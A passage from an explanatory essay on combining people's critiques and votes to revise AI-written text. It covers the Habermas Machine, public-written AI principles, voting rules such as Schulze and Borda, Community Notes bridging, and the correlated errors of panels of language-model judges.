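In three further sets of experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first winner in 68, 64 and 66 per cent of choices. This may be partly because the revision came later and they had put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but only some of the later statements came from a machine that had received them. The groups ranked those statements higher, and the difference remained after adjusting for length.

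This comparison varies only whether the model sees the critiques, so it is good evidence that people's critiques improve the text by their own judgment, beyond the benefit of a second attempt. The tests of CCSV and Plurals did not include such a comparison.

The critiques also changed how much weight a statement gave to the minority. To measure this, the researchers converted the texts into numbers and placed every opinion and statement on a line running from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated the minority's weight w. In simplified form:

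statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised statements. On a line with the minority at 0 and the majority at 100, the first statement is at 71 and the revision at 64. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, so the minority has more to object to. The measure is rough, because an opinion's place on the line has a correlation of only 0.64 with the writer's own rating of how much they agree.

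Participants tended to move toward the majority view, even though the statements moved toward the minority view. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

### How far people moved

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within a group as the gap between the percentages on each side. If 80 per cent agree that taxes are too high and 20 per cent disagree, the group scores 60 points. After the discussions with the machine, the average score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three sets of experiments. In a group of five, one person changing sides can turn a 3–2 split into 4–1, which adds 40 points, so an average rise of eight points equals one such change in every five discussions.

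Agreement could also rise because people learn what others think. In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statements. Their agreement fell by half a point, indistinguishable from no change. The difference between the two kinds of discussion was statistically significant, so the group statements seem to have had an effect that the opinions alone did not.

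That effect may not depend on AI, and a good joint statement may be enough to produce it. In an exploratory analysis of the experiment with human mediators, views also converged when the human's statement beat the machine's.

Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent of discussions and had not changed in 60 per cent. Yet in two-thirds of discussions they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did. Some may simply have found the statement better written than a paragraph they had produced in five minutes.

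### A representative sample

Most participants came from an online recruitment service. To test the machine on a broader public, Tessler and colleagues had the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruit 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023 and discussed nine questions.

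Participants endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the online recruits had, and agreement rose again. The comparisons with human mediators and with reading opinions still come only from the online recruits.

Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also look for shifts across the whole assembly. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The evidence for shifts on the minimum wage, national pride and net zero was weaker, and views on Brexit did not move. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements explained these changes. However, the assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage, so people may have persuaded one another with unchecked claims.

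### What remains untested

The groups had no more than five members, small enough for a person to do the job too. The researchers also screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments, and no real decision depended on the result. Staff would have more reason to exaggerate their objections to a memo that set their working hours. The machine takes all opinions at face value and cannot check facts.

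*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, by several of the same researchers, discusses what would have to change before governments could use such a system. They worry that the reward model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, and a wrong prediction amounts to a miscounted vote. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. This would also help an employer whose receptionist writes two lines while the manager writes twenty.

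They also expect that statements for very large groups could become short and bland, and they propose working in stages to prevent this. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would first draft a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. Nobody has shown that this works, and it could drop the views of scattered minorities. If one person at every table held a view, a tenth of the residents would share it, but it could be missing from all 100 first-stage statements. The researchers also leave open whether people would take part in good faith and trust the result once real political interests were involved.

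### Written critiques or votes?

Writing a critique takes more effort than picking a favourite, and participants in the Habermas Machine do both. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) tested whether written critiques are worth the extra effort. They work at Microsoft and wanted good model answers about listed companies to test other systems with. One query was for T-Mobile US's average profit margin over the past five years.

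For each query, finance professionals saw answers from three chatbots. They chose the best and wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it. In total, 411 people wrote 3,853 critiques on 520 queries, each in less than five minutes. The researchers estimate that an expert would need two to four hours to write one answer from scratch.

A language model then wrote two revisions of the winning answer. For the first, it received the main points of the written critiques. For the second, it received only the winning answer and the two losing ones, and had to work out what made the winner better and how to improve it further. Another 100 professionals rated the original and both revisions on 50 of the queries without knowing which was which.

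| Version | Average rating out of 10 | Queries on which it rated highest |
|---|---|---|
| Original winner | 6.87 | 18 |
| Revised from written critiques | 7.33 | 22 |
| Revised from votes | 7.29 | 10 |

Both revisions beat the original by a small but statistically significant margin, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Ling and colleagues had expected the written critiques to produce the better revision. They may not have done so partly because they contained so little. The average suggestion for improvement was 12 words long, and almost a third were blank or had five words at most.

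The averages don't show some differences between the versions. The critique version ranked first on more than twice as many queries as the vote version, and its best answers had more of the detail that finance professionals look for. The vote version was better at cutting. It reduced one rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the critique version kept much of the irrelevant material. This may be because people who are asked how to improve an answer think first of things to add.

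Revision also made some good answers worse. Originals rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average, while the weakest gained up to 4. Part of this pattern is probably a statistical artefact, because an original that happened to receive generous ratings will appear to get worse even if the rewrite is just as good. Still, the original came top on 18 of the 50 queries, so an employer should keep the first draft among the options when staff vote.

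The study did not test answers that a model rewrote without critiques or votes. A current model might improve these answers by itself, so the experts may have contributed less than the ratings suggest. The study also used the 50 queries on which the first group had agreed most about the best answer. Written reasons may matter more when people disagree, because a split vote gives a model little guidance.

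For the memo, votes would leave out too much. A model can infer why experts prefer a company profile with a table, because it was trained on thousands of similar documents, but it can't infer from a parent's vote when the nursery closes.

### Principles written by the public

People can also write general rules for a model to follow on any request. Bai and colleagues wanted a wider set of stakeholders to revise the 16 principles in their critique loop. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a joint project of Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's.

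The sample matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region. It left out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a pilot. The screening therefore excluded some people who will still be affected by chatbots that others use.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that they thought training could not meet, which left 275.

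To choose among these, Huang and colleagues used a form of bridging, which favours texts approved by people who usually disagree with one another over texts approved by a simple majority. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement's score is the share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

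Group A had 708 members and group B had 386. Suppose 95 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B agree with one statement, while 78 per cent of each group agree with another. The first has slightly more support overall (79 per cent compared with 78) but a lower score (0.48 compared with 0.61).

Neither would have made the final list. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, so that they could compare the two fairly. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which requires about 85 per cent agreement in both groups. The public's constitution therefore contains only principles that large majorities in both groups supported. It offers little guidance on questions that divide the public, where developers need guidance most.

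Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer.

These results show that public principles can change a model without making it less capable. But the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the model behaved as the public wanted. They chose a lower bias score as their test of success, and participants might have chosen a different test. An employer could use staff principles more cheaply by putting them in a system prompt or giving them to critics as their standard. But it would then have to ask the staff whether the memos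 had improved.

### Who can overrule the public

The participants had no control over what happened to their principles. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks public involvement from 0, where a company or other authority decides alone, to 5, where a democratic system controls a whole area of decisions, including when and how to consult people. It places Collective Constitutional AI at level 1, where public input informs the company's decision but doesn't bind it. Anthropic merged and slightly reworded the principles before training the research model, and later used one of the clauses to train a model it released.

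To reach level 2, Anthropic would have had to decide in advance how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it could reject them. At level 3, the results would have been binding as long as they were feasible. An employer faces the same choice, and staff who write rules for the memo should know beforehand whether management can remove them.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. A model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

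The participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent is hard to interpret because, if it refers to pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. That training may have led it to agree with people even where the Spec is vague.

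OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. The company's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

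The participants never saw the final proposals, so OpenAI can't be sure that it understood their views correctly. They also judged each answer in isolation, so someone who preferred a permissive answer about erotica may not have considered what the same rule would mean for children. This exercise also seems to belong at level 1 by the standard of Ovadya and colleagues. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as an area the company is still investing in.

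### Experts who can test their rules

People who write rules often can't tell what a model will do with them. Feng, Kuo and colleagues saw this over 15 weeks in 2024, when nine mental health experts drafted rules for OpenAI on how a model should respond to people in distress. The experts had no model that followed their draft, so they couldn't see whether a rule worked or had side effects. They also spent a lot of time on wording.

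*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool designed to solve this problem. Several experts write rules in a shared document, and each can test a model on sample conversations beside it. The model receives the current draft as its system prompt, so the draft is in effect a steering prompt. The experts can change a rule and see a new answer at once. They can also edit the model's answer directly, and a second model then suggests a rule that would have produced the edited version.

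Twenty-two experts in mental health and law tested PolicyPad in eight small groups. Each group spent 25 minutes writing rules with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler version. The simpler version had a shared document and a model that followed the draft, but lacked the built-in conversations, suggested rules and checklist for good rules.

With PolicyPad, 40 rules (51.9 per cent) contained something missing from existing policies, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, compared with 10 rules (18.2 per cent) with the simpler version. One group of lawyers wrote that the model should answer "what can I do" questions but refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. Another wanted the model to ask where the user lives before giving a full answer, because the law depends on it. Mental health experts wanted crisis numbers to appear with very little text around them.

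The novelty scores are somewhat uncertain. A model first screened out the rules it classified as familiar, and two members of the research team judged the rest. Their initial agreement was 0.41 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts also accepted every rule the second model suggested. Feng and colleagues do not separate these suggestions from the rules experts wrote unaided, so some of the added novelty may have come from the second model.

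New rules aren't necessarily better. Other experts in the same field agreed with both sets of rules equally and found them equally important, with typical ratings of 4 out of 5. The experts saw the model's answers change as they had intended, but the study did not test whether the changes would serve clients or patients better.

The experts rarely challenged one another within their groups, perhaps out of politeness, but the groups differed on important points, such as whether a model should act like a therapist at all and whether it should suggest what a user with a legal problem should do next. A group that agrees quickly may have left out an objection that another group would have raised. The Habermas Machine avoids some of this social pressure by collecting opinions and critiques in private. An employer could combine the two methods by having staff write their objections alone, then edit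 the rules together while they watch the memo change.

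## How are conflicting judgements turned into one answer?

When no single wording can satisfy every critic, a system can resolve the conflict by having the model that rewrites the draft follow one critique more closely than another, or by using an explicit aggregation rule to choose between finished drafts.

### What the rewriting model decides

A rewriting model receives the critiques as text, and usually nobody specifies how much each should count. Researchers can only estimate the weights afterwards. They did this for the Habermas Machine and found that its revisions gave minorities more than proportional influence. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that this opacity can undermine the legitimacy of the result. An explicit rule is easier to inspect, and the organisers can replace it with one that gives minorities more influence.

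The phrasing of a critique may also affect its weight. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine leading models three dilemmas in which instructions conflicted with people's interests. In one, an agent detects a chemical leak and must either stop it at once or wait for a legal review. The researchers worded each dilemma in five ways without changing the relevant facts, and this alone shifted how often a model took a particular action by up to 99 percentage points. None of the dilemmas involved merging critiques, but a model this sensitive to wording might favour the parents or the managers depending on how each group phrased its case.

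Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Most let a single agent make the final decision or used plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins. The researchers found one system that added up numerical scores and none that used a fuller ranking of the options. The Habermas Machine and Habermolt, by contrast, do use rankings.

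Zhao and colleagues also compared voting with letting one agent decide. Ten agents built on the same model ranked the answers to multiple-choice questions. On a test of general knowledge, one GPT-4 agent chosen at random was right 75.6 per cent of the time. An extra agent that read all ten rankings before deciding was right 82.1 per cent of the time, and six voting rules scored between 81.9 and 82.5 per cent. Across the models and tests, the extra agent usually did no better than a vote, although it cost more to run.

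The deciding agent could also give weight to worthless advice. When the researchers showed it random rankings, one Qwen model scored 36.7 per cent on science questions, compared with 85.8 per cent for a single agent. These models are old and, unlike a memo about working hours, the questions had right answers. But the experiment gives no reason to expect a model to combine judgements better than a simple count.

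### Five people and three drafts

Suppose the employer has three drafts. Draft A keeps everyone in the office until half past five, draft B lets parents leave early twice a week, and draft C ends everyone's day at four. The five employees rate each draft from 0 to 10. The first three want late cover, and the other two are parents.

| Draft | Ratings | Average | Lowest rating | Drafts it beats one-to-one |
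|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9, 1, 1 | 5.8 | 1 | B and C |
| B | 8, 8, 8, 4, 4 | 6.4 | 4 | C |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 8, 8 | 6.2 | 5 | none |

The averaging rule, which economists call utilitarian, chooses the draft with the highest mean rating:

average(x) = (1 / number of people) × sum of everyone's ratings of x

B wins. The rule assumes that a one-point difference means the same for everyone, so a point lost by one person cancels out a point gained by another.

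The worst-case rule, often named after the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at the least satisfied person:

worst case(x) = the lowest rating that anyone gives x

C wins, because nobody rates it below 5. To use this rule, the employer must instead know whether a 5 from a staff member means more satisfaction than a 4 from a parent. If the employer rescales each person's ratings so that their favourite gets 10 and their least favourite gets 0, B wins, because its lowest rating is about 4.3 while A and C each have a lowest rating of 0. Nobody has changed their mind, so C's win depended on treating different people's original ratings as directly comparable.

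Pairwise majority compares two drafts at a time and counts how many people prefer each. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a one-to-one vote. The rule doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one draft to another, so it ignores that three people prefer A to B by only one point, while the parents prefer B to A by three.

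People can also gain by exaggerating their ratings. If one parent raises their rating of C from 8 to 10, C's average rises to 6.6 and C overtakes B. Under the worst-case rule, a staff member could make A win by rating both B and C 0, because A's lowest rating is 1. Rankings don't allow this kind of exaggeration. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* lists both problems as drawbacks of the scores used in an earlier version of the Habermas Machine, for which researchers had tried rules ranging from the average to the worst case.

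However, a rule that ignores strength of feeling can reject a draft that everyone rates highly. Suppose a rewriting model produces draft D, which ends the day at four but pays volunteers to answer the phones until half past five. The three staff rate it 8 and the parents rate it 7. D has an average of 7.6 and a lowest rating of 7, so it easily wins under both of those rules. Pairwise majority still chooses A, because three people like it slightly better.

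### How the Schulze method works

Pairwise majority can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose two colleagues join the group and the parents change their minds about A and B. Three people now rank the original drafts A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three, so every draft loses to another.

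The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, resolves such cycles. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, defines it by means of chains of one-to-one comparisons:

1. For every pair of drafts, count how many people prefer each one. These counts are the links.
2. Find the chains of links that lead from one draft to another. A chain is only as strong as its weakest link.
3. Compare the strongest chain from X to Y with the strongest chain from Y to X. The draft with the stronger chain ranks higher.
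4. Choose the draft that no other draft outranks.

The direct link from C to A has a strength of 4. Both links in the chain from A to C through B have a strength of 5, so A outranks C. A also outranks B, because its direct link to B has a strength of 5 and B's best chain back, through C, has a strength of 4. A therefore wins, which overrides the narrowest of the three majorities, the one that prefers C to A. When a Condorcet winner exists, as in the original five-person example, the Schulze method always chooses it.

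The method also resists clones, or near copies of an option, which are likely when one model writes all the options. Suppose the model writes three versions of A, and each of the three staff in the original group prefers a different version. Under plurality voting, C wins with two first choices, because each version of A has only one. Under the Schulze method, every version of A still beats C by three votes to two, so one of them wins.

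Duplicates can also distort other ranked methods, such as the Borda count, which gives points for each place. With three drafts, a first place earns two points and a second place one, so A wins with 6 points, ahead of B with 5 and C with 4. If the model adds a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below the original, a first place earns three points and B beats A by 10 to 9. According to research that Libert and colleagues summarise, ordinary fine-tuning on human preferences implicitly follows a Borda rule when it has no information about how the raters differ.

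Voting rules resist strategic voting to different degrees. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, measured how often some group of voters could get a result they preferred by misreporting their rankings. The data came from Netflix film ratings and political elections, with 3 to 11 candidates. With three candidates, the Schulze method was about as vulnerable as plurality voting in the Netflix data. With more candidates, it was less vulnerable than plurality. It was less vulnerable than Borda throughout. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, was the hardest to manipulate. But under instant-runoff voting, moving a candidate up some ballots can make that candidate lose.

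Durand explains these differences with a simple model in which each voter has some probability of holding a shared ranking and otherwise holds a random one. In a large electorate, manipulation is almost always possible when that probability is below a critical value and almost never possible above it. The critical value depends on the rule and the number of candidates. A draft with a broad lead is therefore much safer from manipulation than one with a narrow lead.

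*Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) proves that a computer can efficiently work out how a group should misreport its rankings to manipulate the Schulze method. None of this research covers the Habermas Machine's simulated stage, in which a model predicts the rankings, so anyone trying to influence that stage would have to mislead the model through what they write.

### Giving minorities a veto

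The Schulze method lets a slim majority overrule everyone else, and its resistance to clones can make this worse. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, the insult wins with only a slight majority in its favour. The researchers add that this resistance covers only exact clones, so near copies that people rank differently can still affect the result.

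They propose choosing from the proportional veto core, a set of options that no group is entitled to block. A group can block a draft if all its members prefer a large enough share of the other drafts:

share of drafts the group prefers > 1 − the group's share of the people

The two parents are 40 per cent of the five employees, so to block a draft they must prefer more than 60 per cent of the drafts to it. They prefer two of the three (67 per cent) to A, so they can block it. The other three employees need more than 40 per cent and can block C in the same way. Nobody can block B, so it is the only draft left. Finding this compromise doesn't require comparing how strongly people feel.

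It gives up resistance to clones in return. If the model adds a slightly worse copy of A, then B and C make up only half of the drafts, and the parents can no longer block A. The staff, who prefer both versions of A to B, can now block B. Chooi and colleagues consider this dependence on the mix of drafts useful, because an insult that the model rarely writes becomes easy to block. The dependence also means that the people affected have to accept the source of the drafts as fair.

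The researchers tested several rules by having GPT-5-mini write 100 statements on each of six topics, then rank them in the role of 100 simulated people. They gave each rule a random sample of 20 people and 20 statements. They scored the chosen statement by how much extra support a group would need to block it, so 0 is the best score. On abortion, the average was 0.0008 for a veto-based rule, 0.0075 for Borda, 0.0108 for Schulze, 0.0203 for instant-runoff and 0.0865 for plurality. Picking a statement at random did better than plurality, averaging 0.0609. The rules ranked in the same order on data from real elections.

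This test favours the veto-based rule, since it scores every rule by the standard that the veto-based rule is designed to meet. Schulze also falls short by only about one percentage point on average, so its lack of a guarantee for minorities is a better reason to avoid it than its average score. The poor result for plurality is more worrying, because plurality is common in multi-agent systems and CCSV uses a form of it in self-voting.

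### How Community Notes finds common ground

Bridging protects minorities in another way. On the social network X, formerly Twitter, users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that chooses which of these Community Notes to show. It predicts each rating from four parts:

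predicted rating = general mean + rater term + text term + (rater's viewpoint × text's viewpoint)

The general mean reflects how favourable ratings are overall, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers that the software estimates from the pattern of ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. Their product is positive when the rater and the text are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The text term is the approval that the other parts don't explain, and only this term is used as the note's score.

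If the three staff in the memo example are at −1, the parents are at +1, and all five are equally generous, then draft A has a viewpoint of −4 and a base of 5 (the general mean plus the text term). The predicted ratings are 5 + (−1 × −4) = 9 for the staff and 5 + (1 × −4) = 1 for the parents, which match their actual ratings.

| Draft | Base | Viewpoint | Prediction for staff | Prediction for parents |
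|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 6 | −2 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 6.5 | +1.5 | 5 | 8 |

The general mean is the same for every draft, so C has the highest text term and wins. Each base is the midpoint between the two camps' ratings, regardless of how many people are in each camp. Bridging therefore stops a large camp from outvoting a small one, but it would also give one parent as much influence as 99 staff.

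The result also depends on where zero lies. If the staff are at −2/3 and the parents at +1, the five positions average zero. The bases are then the plain averages, 5.8, 6.4 and 6.2, and B wins. An employer who uses bridging should therefore check where the software has placed each group. Five people's ratings of three drafts are far too little data to estimate those positions, whereas Community Notes estimates viewpoints from many ratings of many notes.

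The software fits the model by minimising its prediction errors plus a penalty for large terms. In the 2022 version, the penalty on the general mean, rater terms and text terms was five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints. The model therefore attributes as much of the variation in ratings as possible to viewpoint, so a note gets a high text term only if raters with different viewpoints approve of it. A note needed a text term of at least 0.40 to appear publicly, with "helpful" counted as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Unlike the bridging score in Collective Constitutional AI, this method doesn't require sorting people into groups.

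Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that X still uses this type of model, and that in practice left-leaning raters have negative viewpoint values and right-leaning raters have positive ones. They also point out that the penalty pulls text terms toward zero, and that a note with few ratings has too little data to offset this. A good new note can therefore score lower than an equally good old one.

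### What the impossibility results rule out

Several theorems show that no aggregation rule can have every desirable property. The best known, by the economist Kenneth Arrow, shows that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet three conditions: follow unanimous preferences, rank A against B using only how people rank those two, and not simply copy one person. In the earlier example, the Borda count broke the second condition, because adding a copy of B changed the order of A and B.

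Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so it doesn't rule out averaging ratings. As Zhao and colleagues note, rules that add up ratings can meet the second condition, but they may reject the majority's favourite, as they did with A. The theorem also doesn't imply that ranking rules will fail for every group. Pairwise majority gave a clear order in the five-person example, and Durand reports that Condorcet winners are extremely common in real data.

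The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when at least three options can win, any non-random voting rule based on rankings either lets one person decide the outcome or sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences. Eberl and Lederer (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* that a rule that produces a full group ranking can't both follow consistent majorities and remove every incentive to misreport. Measurements like Durand's are useful because these theorems don't show how often misreporting benefits a voter.

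The economist Amartya Sen found a conflict between unanimity and personal freedom. A rule that lets at least two people each decide a private matter must in some cases go against something that everyone prefers. Libert and colleagues cite later work that extends results of this kind to the alignment of AI systems. They argue that if everyone affected prefers the same option and the relevant authorities permit it, it is still reasonable to require that the system not choose a worse one. For the memo, this means rejecting a revision if all five employees prefer the previous draft. The requirement doesn't help to choose between drafts A, B and C, because none of them is better than another for everyone.

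*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) concludes that deliberation avoids Arrow's theorem because the agents negotiate a compromise. It describes 600 debates in which two language-model agents with different ethical instructions divided scarce resources among patients. In several cases, neither agent's first proposal was fair by the study's criteria, but their joint decision was. Negotiation can produce a better option, such as draft D, but the group still has to choose between D and the existing drafts, and the theorem applies to any rule that makes this choice from rankings.

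### Passing uncertain cases to people

A system can also leave the choice to a person when judgements conflict. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. Three different models debate a multiple-choice question over four rounds, and each gives a probability for every answer. The software averages the probabilities for each answer and keeps every answer whose average is above a threshold. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses between them, and if none remains, a person reviews the whole case.

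To set the threshold, the researchers use questions with known answers. They record how much probability the models gave to each correct answer, then choose a threshold low enough to keep at least 95 per cent of correct answers. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the average probabilities for three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two answers remain, so the system passes the question to a person even though one has a clear lead.

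In 586 cases, the models unanimously agreed on a wrong answer by the end of the debate. The procedure referred 81.9 per cent of these to a person but would have let the system act on the other 106 or so. Simpler rules, such as acting only when the top probability is high enough, caught about as many. The procedure adds a list of plausible answers and a guarantee that the list will contain the correct one at least 95 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds on average over questions similar to those used to set the threshold. It doesn't ensure that an answer is correct when it is the only one left, and it doesn't cover a system that stops the debate as soon as one answer remains.

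An employer can't set such a threshold for a memo, because there are no past memos with known correct answers. Uncertainty about people's preferences is easier to deal with. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* suggests that the Habermas Machine could request more information from a person when its prediction of how they would rank the statements is uncertain.

The employer could also apply several rules to the same ratings and pass the decision to a person whenever the results differ. Among drafts A to D, D wins under averaging and the worst-case rule, while A wins under pairwise majority. That person would see that choosing D instead of A lowers the rating from each of the three staff by one point and raises the rating from each parent by six. They could then ask the staff whether that one point reflects a serious objection.

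## Are several model critics more reliable than one?

If five model critics all overlook the receptionist's objection, no rule for combining their judgements will recover it. How much a panel adds depends on how much its members' mistakes overlap and on whether they form their views before or after reading one another's comments.

### What nine independent judges could achieve

The usual argument for panels is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each judge has the same probability p of picking the right one. If p is above one half and the judges err independently, the majority is right more often than any single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the panel grows. If p is below one half, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

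For an odd number of judges k, the majority is right with probability

P = sum over j from (k + 1) / 2 to k of C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j judges out of k. When each judge is right 68 per cent of the time, a panel of three reaches about 76 per cent and a panel of nine about 87 per cent.

Suppose the employer asks nine models whether the company's parents would accept the memo. Independence means that a mistake by one model gives no information about whether the others are mistaken. But all nine may have learned from similar articles that parents like Fridays at home. If this company's parents would rather have Wednesdays, all nine will be wrong. In the extreme case, where the models always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time, as often as one model.

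### The effective number of votes

Most real panels fall between these extremes. If a panel's errors are correlated, its effective number of votes is the number of fully independent judges that would provide the same amount of information.

To calculate it, score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let v be the variance of one judge's scores. Let r be the average correlation between two judges' scores, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make them on the same questions. The sum of k judges' scores has a variance of k × v from the individual judges, plus k × (k − 1) × r × v from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the panel's average score:

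v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For n independent judges, the variance would be v / n. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The same correction reduced the liberal parents' 300 choices between charter schools to the equivalent of 125. As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent judges, n, approaches 1 / r, where r is the correlation between judges. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand judges are equivalent to about two independent ones.

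Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "Staff may work from home on Fridays" contradicts "Everyone must be in the office on Fridays". A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. On the main dataset of 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of votes was

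9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The first five models provided 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four added only 0.22. At this correlation, no panel, however large, could exceed about 2.6 effective votes.

Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs and on a task in which the models chose the better of two hypotheses. The last column of the table shows how accurate a majority would be if each model made its typical mistakes independently of the others.

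| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, sentence pairs | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI, sentence pairs | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI, two hypotheses | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The 94 per cent for MNLI is higher than Condorcet's 87 per cent partly because the task has three possible answers, so mistaken votes can split between the two wrong ones. The real panel scored far below 94 per cent. It matched the best model on one dataset and did worse on the other two.

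Unanimous agreement was also weak evidence that an answer was right. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI pairs, and 9.1 per cent of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02 per cent of such cases. If nine critics find nothing wrong with the memo, the employer has some evidence in its favour, but much less than nine independent approvals would provide.

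### Why different brands and better counting did not help

Kohli's panel already included models from different developers, but their errors were still correlated. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate model from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard pairs.

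Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent. The difficulty of the questions doesn't explain the overlap either, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

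Kohli then tried more sophisticated ways of combining the answers. One method, from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, uses the pattern of votes to estimate how often each model confuses one answer with another. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7 to 89.5 per cent but lowered it on MNLI from 72.0 to 70.7. Giving more accurate models more weight added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere, even though this method used some of the correct answers to set the weights. Giving less weight to models with similar errors beat a plain majority on two datasets but did worse on AlphaNLI. When all nine models give the same wrong answer, every set of weights produces that answer.

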